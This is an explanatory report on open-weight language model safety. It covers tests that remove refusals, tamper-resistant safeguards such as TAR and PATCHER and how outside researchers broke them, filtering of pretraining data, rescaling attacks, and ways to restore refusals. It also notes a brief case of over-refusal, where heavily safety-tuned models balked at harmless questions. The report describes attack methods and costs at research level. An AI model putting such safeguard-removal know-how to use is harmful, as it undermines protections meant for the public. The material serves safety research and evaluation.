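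Kimi K3 compares better with other open-weight models, which were the baseline in much of OpenAI's study. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June. It scored 24% on the browser test and reached step 11 in the network. Although Kimi K3 was well behind the best hosted models, publishing its weights would let anyone download a model more capable of hacking than those already available.

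Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, so there may be little safety gap to find in this area. Removing refusals adds nothing where a model isn't refusing, as with the small Qwen models and with gpt-oss on its hacking puzzles. The US hosted models had their outside safeguards switched off for the tests, so filters do not explain the difference between them and Kimi K3.

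UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They reported no results for biology or chemistry, where refusals may hide more of what a model can do, or for a version of the model with extra training. An outside tester with only hosted access can measure what the model does on request, but needs the weights or the developer's cooperation to find out what an attacker could modify it to do. Developers could provide either one before publishing the weights, when the findings can still affect whether they do.

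Moonshot's October launch post for the next version of its model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, said the company had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before the planned release of the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On November 9, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that in FAR.AI's test, the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% once the testers had bypassed its safeguards.

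The bypass multiplied the compliance term in the earlier formula by up to 330. Moonshot reduced exploit-writing ability, which lowers the competence term instead. That could still limit harm after refusals fail, if an attacker can't easily train the skill back in.

### How often developers publish such tests

Few developers have published results for a version of their model without safeguards. Dombrowski's team reviewed the leading open-weight developers in 2025 and found that Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported that Qwen 2.5 had low compliance with requests about subjects such as fraud and crime, apparently without first trying to remove its refusals. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

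Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, Casper's group took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of deliberate tampering, and Casper's group knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They caution that a developer may run tests without publishing them.

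OpenAI trained away gpt-oss's refusals and reported that almost none remained. Yet by July 2026, a claim was circulating that no major open-weight release had come with a published test of removing its own guardrails. Taken literally, this overlooks gpt-oss, but the claim may be about tests of how much effort and skill the removal takes, and whether some approaches fail. OpenAI's paper covers that only briefly, because it treats removal as a first step that an attacker can be expected to complete. It focuses instead on how dangerous the model becomes after an attacker has altered it.

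Gpt-oss is no longer the only example of the first kind. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which also offers Inkling, says the pre-release tests included versions with suppressed refusals. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

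Thinking Machines' reasoning is similar to OpenAI's and has a similar main limitation. Neither company was releasing a model at the frontier of capability, so each could point to others that were already about as capable. Thinking Machines accepts that this comparison is not sufficient and says it also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or because it handles images and sound. A developer whose open-weight model is clearly the strongest available could not make this comparison and would need to show that the altered model is itself safe enough.

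The principle now has wide support among researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Some developers are also moving towards the principle. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper's group looked for, but in November 2026 the company published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the capability levels that trigger concern before release should be lower for open-weight models, because no later control can contain the risk.

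There is still no standard way to run the test. Casper and colleagues note that results vary with the kind of alteration, the training material and small technical settings, and that trying every combination would cost too much. They worry that a developer could exploit this by adding a superficial safeguard that survives the test it has chosen. A report that a model remained safe after tampering is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried and whether anyone outside the developer tried too.

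## Judging a claim of tamper resistance

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and their papers often report that a safeguard survived hundreds or thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Other researchers have since broken several of these safeguards, in some cases by running the original test a few more times.

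### Two designs

An attacker who fine-tunes a model wants it to answer harmful requests and remain competent. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen recent defences by which of these aims they are designed to block. Twelve are mainly designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn, but are designed so that the learning ruins its general ability.

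TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, belongs to the larger group. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeat a loop:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.

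In the main experiments the simulated attacks lasted 64 steps and the loop ran 750 times. The training looks for the weights, θ, that give the lowest value of this sum:

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over different attacks. L_TR is a loss that is lower the better the safeguard has survived. L_retain protects ordinary ability, and is the model's error in predicting ordinary text plus a penalty for letting its internal activity drift from what it was before the loop began. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Without the L_retain term, a developer could score perfectly on resistance by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model useless.

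SEAM, one of the three self-destructing designs, uses a different mechanism. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the model's errors fastest. SEAM trains the model to refuse in the usual way, but also trains it so that the gradient for harmful answers points in the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary tasks. Each step towards better harmful answers is then meant to make the model worse at everything else. If the design works, an attacker who fine-tunes the model to comply will be left with one that is no longer competent enough to be useful.

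Zloczower and colleagues argue that the two designs share a weakness. The developer trains the model to resist a limited range of attacks, such as attacks of 64 steps, and then publishes the weights. An attacker can then choose the data, the method and the length of training, and nothing ensures that the protection still works as the weights move further from the published ones.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

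TAR's main experiments concerned knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa's team suppressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge of subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and used TAR to make the suppression hard to undo. They wrote in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tested 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

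The conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reduced the number of fine-tuning steps its safeguards are said to withstand from "thousands" to "hundreds". It covers 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default. The abstract no longer calls tamper resistance "a tractable problem" and says only that progress on it is possible.

The table gives the conference version's results as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

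| Subject | Weapons-related score, no defence | After attacks, four other defences | After attacks, TAR | Ordinary knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 to 66.0 | 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 to 47.5 | 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 to 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

Averaged over all the attacks, TAR did much better than the alternatives, though it lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by about ten points. But a real attacker would use whichever attack worked. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, but four brought its score back to 60% or more. The most successful reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. The paper includes these individual results, so a careful reader could have seen the problem without running any experiments.

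TAR's benefit for refusals is small, even by its developers' own figures. After five kinds of fine-tuning, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9% of a standard set of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversational quality, while the other scored 8.1.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the published TAR model by repeating three of the original biology attacks with the original code. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score only to about 45%. The original software had in effect presented the training examples in the same order every time, so Qi's team shuffled them and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range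 of their results, but for all three attacks the most successful run restored the model's score to more than 60%.

Small changes to the training schedule made the attack succeed far more consistently, with no noticeable increase in computation. TAR's resistance seemed to depend on training becoming unstable in the first few steps, so ordinary ways of keeping training stable largely overcame it. Tamirisa's team had noticed a similar fault in an earlier approach, which disrupted only the start of an attack, and had chosen TAR's loss function to avoid it.

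The suppressed knowledge had also stayed in the model. Most of the weapons-related score came back when Qi's team fine-tuned the model on harmless material that should not have contained any of that knowledge. They raised the first published TAR model's score without changing its weights. It scored about 25% in the standard test, which checks which option the model ranks highest, but more than 45% when they put the questions in a normal chat format and read the whole answer.

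Tamirisa's team released a second TAR model that no longer had this flaw, but it often answered harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama, and 21.1% on programming problems, compared with 54.7%. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects. On one set of 330 requests, it gave fully harmful answers to 18.8%, compared with 4.3% for the original. The attempt to suppress one kind of dangerous knowledge had apparently weakened the model's existing refusals.

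*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis by Zhang (2025), also found that results varied. TAR made the model more resistant than one without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. An attacker needs only one successful run, so a safeguard that holds in most runs is just an inconvenience.

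### Broader tests in 2026

TAR might be weaker than other defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether others did better, using nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, most with no special protection. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a knowledge exam by more than a tenth. An AI judge rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they met the request.

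All 21 models reached more than 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other researchers had protected and published. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, more than the other defences, but the model it protected scored about 0.18 on the knowledge exam before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain's team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, but none of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

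The same defences sometimes worked against a much weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered one Qwen model's harmfulness score after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models. A company worried about a few bad examples in its customer-service data might therefore benefit from a defence that would not stop a deliberate attacker.

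Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps). They repeated the attack at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. That count includes a rise of only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average rise of 0.372 is more informative. So is the result for Llama 3.1 under the strongest version of the attack, where the defences made almost no difference. After three passes through the data, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

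Other models gave more varied results. The table shows four runs under the strongest version of the attack.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451, 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574, 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455, 0.255 |
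| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425, 0.378 |

CTRAP is a self-destructing design, like SEAM, but the attacked model lost only about seven points of ability while becoming far more harmful. VAA, which tries to keep the model's refusals stable when its weights change, did better. On Qwen3 it left the attacker with a badly damaged model, and on Zephyr it kept harmfulness low throughout. But the protected Zephyr was already much less able than the unprotected one, which scored 0.664. Zloczower's team ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples, so they can't say whether VAA would survive a longer or different attack on Zephyr. They did not test SEAM, and Hossain's team did not report results for it.

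If defences fail because their developers simulate attacks that are too short, an obvious remedy is to simulate longer ones. TAR makes this expensive, because each adjustment of the original model needs a fresh simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. Its developers run a simulated attack of 300 steps and record δ, the total change it makes to the weights. They then train the model to give safe answers both with and without that change, using the loss

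α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L measures the model's error in producing safe responses, and α, which they set to one half, is the importance they give to the attacked version. They reuse the same δ for 1,000 training steps before simulating another attack. The whole process takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

The main tests used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and an attack that trained it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. When the harmful examples came from the collection that the developers had used for their simulated attacks, the model trained with PATCHER complied with 18% of one set of harmful requests after the attack, compared with 56% for the model given ordinary safety training. When the examples came from a less familiar collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. On two other sets of requests, PATCHER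 helped more against the less familiar examples, reducing compliance from 25% to 16% and from 71% to 57%.

These are the developers' own results, though each is averaged over five runs. The results suggest that simulating longer attacks strengthens the protection, but that the protection is partly specific to the attacks the developers anticipated. Lengthening the simulation brought large gains up to about 300 steps and smaller ones after that. The protection weakened as the attacker used more examples.

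### What resistance costs an attacker

Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found a large gap between what developers reported and what outsiders found. As Hossain and colleagues summarise the review, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testing supports only several hundred for the best methods. (Casper is also an author of *TamperBench*, so the two are not entirely separate opinions.)

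The history of TAR fits this estimate. Its developers first reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi's team restored most of the suppressed score with 1,000-step attacks. For many other defences, an estimate of several hundred steps may be too high. In most runs by Zloczower's team, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. None of these tests covers data filtering.

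Even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Qi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 steps of their attack on the 8-billion-parameter TAR model took roughly 900 quadrillion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 40 minutes to do this, which would cost around $2 at a rental price of $3 an hour. At the same rate, 5,000 steps would cost about $10, and trying 40 variations of a 1,000-step attack would cost about $80. Costs rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so 5,000 steps on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost a little under $100. These estimates exclude the attacker's time and the work of collecting examples, but they are still closer to the few dollars it takes to remove ordinary refusals than to the cost of training a comparable model.

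Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi's team, despite their results, accept that existing methods may make attacks harder for some attackers, and that protection against accidental damage is worth having. Someone who tries one standard recipe may well give up if it fails or leaves them with a model that produces gibberish, and they don't know why. Tamirisa's team assumed an attacker who would spend much less than the cost of pretraining, and never claimed to stop one with unlimited resources.

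The reply is less convincing when the weights are public, because deterring most people achieves little if one person succeeds and shares the result. It is more convincing for a host that sells fine-tuning, because the host can limit how many steps a customer runs and refuse repeated attempts. Resistance to a few hundred steps could be valuable there.

### A checklist for claims

Someone reading that a model is tamper-resistant can ask five questions.

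1. **Who tested it?** Developers know their own defence best but have little incentive to break it, and outsiders find mistakes that they miss. Qi's team also examined RepNoise, a defence whose developers had reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. About three-quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The most useful tests come from people outside the developer's team who have the actual weights and the freedom to design attacks against that particular defence.

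2. **Which kinds of change did they try?** Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which may certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A long list of attacks can be less varied than it looks. Of the 28 in TAR's preprint, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology data. Nor is fine-tuning the only threat: Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that cheap changes of other kinds raised compliance from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

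3. **How many steps did the attack last, and what would it cost?** The number of steps means little without the size of each batch. The 3,375 steps in the study by Zloczower's team processed 27,000 examples, counting repeats, while 1,000 steps in the larger attacks by Qi's team processed 64,000. A price in dollars is easier to compare. It also helps to know whether harmfulness was still rising when the test ended, and how quickly an unprotected copy gave way under the same attack.

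4. **What was the worst result over repeated runs?** An average describes the typical attempt, whereas an attacker keeps the best one. A claim based on one run per attack, or on an average over many attacks, leaves this question open. The repeats should differ in their random starting conditions, and the testers should also try reasonable variations in how they put questions to the model.

5. **How much ordinary ability did the safeguard cost?** One exam is not enough to answer this. TAR's second release lost about 11 points on a broad knowledge exam but nearly all of its ability in school mathematics. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured safety and ability every 100 steps during 500-step attacks on eleven models, and multiplied the two so that neither could make up for the loss of the other. TAR had a very high safety score and still came last, because its ability had collapsed.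 An unprotected Microsoft model came first, so a good combined score does not prove that a special defence is at work. Testers should measure ability after the attack as well as before it.

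## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If a model's training data included a dangerous subject, an attacker can get answers about it just by removing the model's refusals. If the developer left the subject out, the attacker has to find the missing information and train the model on it. That should be harder, because a model needs a large body of accurate text to learn a branch of science.

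Developers can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model by filtering the training data, or suppress it afterwards by "unlearning", which means training the finished model further. For an existing model, unlearning takes much less compute than retraining on filtered data, but, as with TAR, a little more training can often restore the suppressed knowledge.

A developer who filters training data may discover only after an expensive training run that the filter missed dangerous material, and may then have to repeat the run.

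### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to see whether filtering could keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search looked for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had drawn from papers on potentially dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, passed without further checks.
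2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged too close to the dangerous subjects. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

Applying both stages to all the training data took 0.83% as much computing as training a model. The keyword search caught about 98% of the relevant documents in the team's tests, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, so the second stage was useful.

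Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific and instructional text. The "strong" filter used only the keyword search and discarded every document it flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless.

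The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the team dropped questions that other AI models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model was never shown the options together, and software checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

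| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Broad knowledge exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may have come from test-taking shortcuts, but the results don't show that filtering removed all the relevant knowledge.

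Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-led the study, describes the team's surprise that removing about a tenth of the training data had so little effect. The researchers came to think that developers were more likely to filter too little than too much. But the models were weak even for their size and had not been trained as chat assistants, and standard exams could miss subtler damage.

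### Filtering compared with unlearning

O'Brien's team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models' biology scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The team reported that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best unlearning methods they tested.

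Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The same training did not change the filtered models' biology scores. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

The team also tried teaching a model false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biology and better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

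The 10,000-step attack still took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material could be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP project, which produced the papers and questions, cost more than $200,000, and its biology material was only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Nobody has established how good an attacker's material must be, so it's unclear how much this obstacle would hinder a well-funded group or one with its own experts.

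A newer experiment suggests that developers could strengthen filtering by also changing pretraining itself. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the 20% of their training text with the most medical content. For some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

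They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

| Protection | Medical text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

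Adding unlearning to filtering helped little, while suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. Suppression only tripled that work at the smallest model size tested, so the benefit may grow with model size. General text prediction worsened only slightly. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, and processing it takes very little compute.

The figure for filtering alone looks much worse than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens did not close the gap, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting the text of medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine.

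### When the user supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use a dangerous document included in its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of an AI model, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstract with the question. After the team added circuit breaking, the filtered models failed to answer even with the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

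The danger depends on how much the model adds to the document. In 2025 the researchers argued in a footnote that the danger was limited, because a person with a search tool could find and read the same material without the model. O'Brien (2026) withdrew that argument as too focused on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can write code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, if someone already has the right papers, an agent could help them understand the material, plan the work and solve problems.

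Lacking background knowledge might still make a model worse at finding and using the right documents, just as a novice searches less effectively than an expert. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

A hosted model's ability to learn from supplied documents can be an advantage. A host could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a specialist database only for vetted researchers. But someone running the same model locally could connect any database to it.

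The University of Oxford (2025) announced *Deep Ignorance* as "a major advance" for the safety of open-weight models. A year later, O'Brien worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents learning, but expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve. O'Brien thinks open-weight models need a way to stop them from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it, and no known technique does this reliably.

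### Which knowledge developers can filter out

Other developers have had mixed results with filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Filtering preserved the model's useful abilities and reduced its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, a worthwhile but partial improvement.

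OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but according to Casper and colleagues, Wallace's team at OpenAI found the filtering ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to find it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or whether filtering works less well for larger models. Either way, a developer's statement that it filtered the training data is not evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

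Filtering seems to work best on whole bodies of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it has been less durable for narrower scientific topics, and for tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien's team suggest that filtering works better on precise facts about a pathogen because these appear in a small share of documents and a model can't state them without having learned them, whereas a model can develop rudeness or a willingness to help a criminal from ordinary text.

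Filtering out harmful text can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. This may be because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a similar objection in the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, arguing that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to tell when someone was using it for malicious purposes. For example, a model trained on little material about pathogens might help with a suspicious laboratory order because it fails to detect the order's purpose.

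O'Brien's team come closest to a reply when they distinguish tendencies from knowledge. They accept that a model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but doubt that this is a reason to teach it the technical details of a weapon. This answers only part of the objection, because recognising a suspicious order may depend on some of those details. Their experiment can't settle this, since they did not train their models to refuse anything.

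The objection that a model without dangerous knowledge may fail to recognise misuse matters most where refusals still work. A host can partly compensate by using a separate filter that has this knowledge. Once someone has removed a model's refusals, its ability to recognise misuse offers little protection anyway.

#### Cybersecurity

Filtering is harder for cybersecurity than for biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Programmers have to understand how a flaw works to fix it, and that understanding is also the first step in exploiting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such closely linked abilities. O'Brien hopes to find out how much knowledge of attacks a developer can remove without making a model worse at ordinary programming, and notes that filtering for biology also looked difficult before it was tried.

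Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the timing of a developer's intervention matters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. But Maier says K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If that is right, removing data from the later stages would not remove what the base had already learned, and fine-tuning might restore the skill fairly easily. O'Brien also thought the reductions on Moonshot's own tests looked weak.

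#### Working out what was removed

A capable model might reconstruct missing knowledge from other things it knows. A reader replying to O'Brien on the forum LessWrong gave the example of a model that has never read about bombs but knows physics and chemistry. If asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly, the model might work out a design. Preventing this would mean removing the general science or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful.

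The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention, so the objection applies mainly to stronger models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's failure on a biology exam is weak evidence of what a frontier model could work out from the same filtered data. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear when dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text, and whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

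### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

In October 2026, an outside team challenged the idea that a model is hard to tamper with because it lacks the relevant information. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could treat missing information as proof that an attacker would need many training steps.

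Rosati's team measured information with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. If a developer leaves out a harmful dataset that is statistically independent of everything else used in training, the mutual information between that dataset and the finished weights is zero. They proved that a model can meet this condition and still learn the harmful task in a single step.

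Their example has one weight, *a*. The input *x* is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is always equal to *x*, and the model's output is *a* × *x*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The model's error is

½(*a* − 1)²

At *a* = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, where the model is always right. Before this step, the model contained no information about the answers, but its structure was already well suited to learning them. Similarly, a language model that has learned general biology well could need little training to learn the part that a developer removed.

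They also argue that two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. If a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged but changes how far the output moves at the next training step. Large language models contain pairs of weights like this, and an attacker can rescale them with little computation and no new data.

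Rosati's team tried this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and kept another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Training questions correct | Held-back questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
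| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the held-back questions. It also made the unfiltered model look slightly more resistant than the published filtered model on those held-back questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights.

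The experiment does not show that much. The team sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, so they did not compare the two under the best attack on each. A six-point gap remained on the held-back questions, but the true gap could be larger or smaller, since the test used only 100 questions and three runs. The team also used all 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, including those that O'Brien's team had excluded as guessable, so some of the improvement may reflect better guessing. They did not repeat the original 10,000-step attack using scientific papers. Their mathematical account of rescaling covers only the simplest training method, and other methods may respond differently.

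Unlearning may also be vulnerable to rescaling. Rosati's team trained a very small language model to sort news articles, then suppressed its ability to recognise two of the topics. Relearning them took 280 training steps without rescaling and 25 with it. This result comes from a single run on an easy task.

Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attacker down, but they object to treating it as a guarantee. The proof rules out a guarantee based only on the absence of information, and the experiment gives good reason to think 10,000 steps reflects the particular attacks tried, rather than a minimum for all attacks. Neither changes the finding that the filtered models contained less of the dangerous knowledge when O'Brien's team released them. The attackers in this experiment also started with more than a thousand expert-written questions and answers, and rescaling a model's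 weights does not help an attacker obtain material of that quality about a real weapon.

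## Putting refusals back and checking that they stay

The simplest way to restore a model's refusals is to discard the altered copy and reload the developer's original file. This takes no training and also reverses any other changes caused by removing the refusals. Retraining the altered copy may leave some of those changes in place. The two models Fafuła tested became more optimistic about share prices after their refusals were removed, and teaching them to refuse harmful requests again would not obviously correct that. Some side effects also differed between the two models, so an operator can't apply a standard correction.

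Reloading the original model doesn't help a company that has spent months fine-tuning it on its own records, because the original file contains none of that work. If the company kept its training data, it can repeat the fine-tuning with examples of refusals mixed in. Otherwise it has to repair the fine-tuned model. Reloading also doesn't help operators who inherit a model without knowing which original it came from, or those whose model never had refusals to restore.

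### Early experiments

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, worked with models that had never been trained to refuse. They fine-tuned early LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. Without the safety examples, a LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the team checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the answers much less harmful and changed scores on three standard tests by less than a point.

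With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as where to "shoot a photo". Models whose safety examples were all phrased as questions complied more often when the same kind of harmful request was phrased as an instruction.

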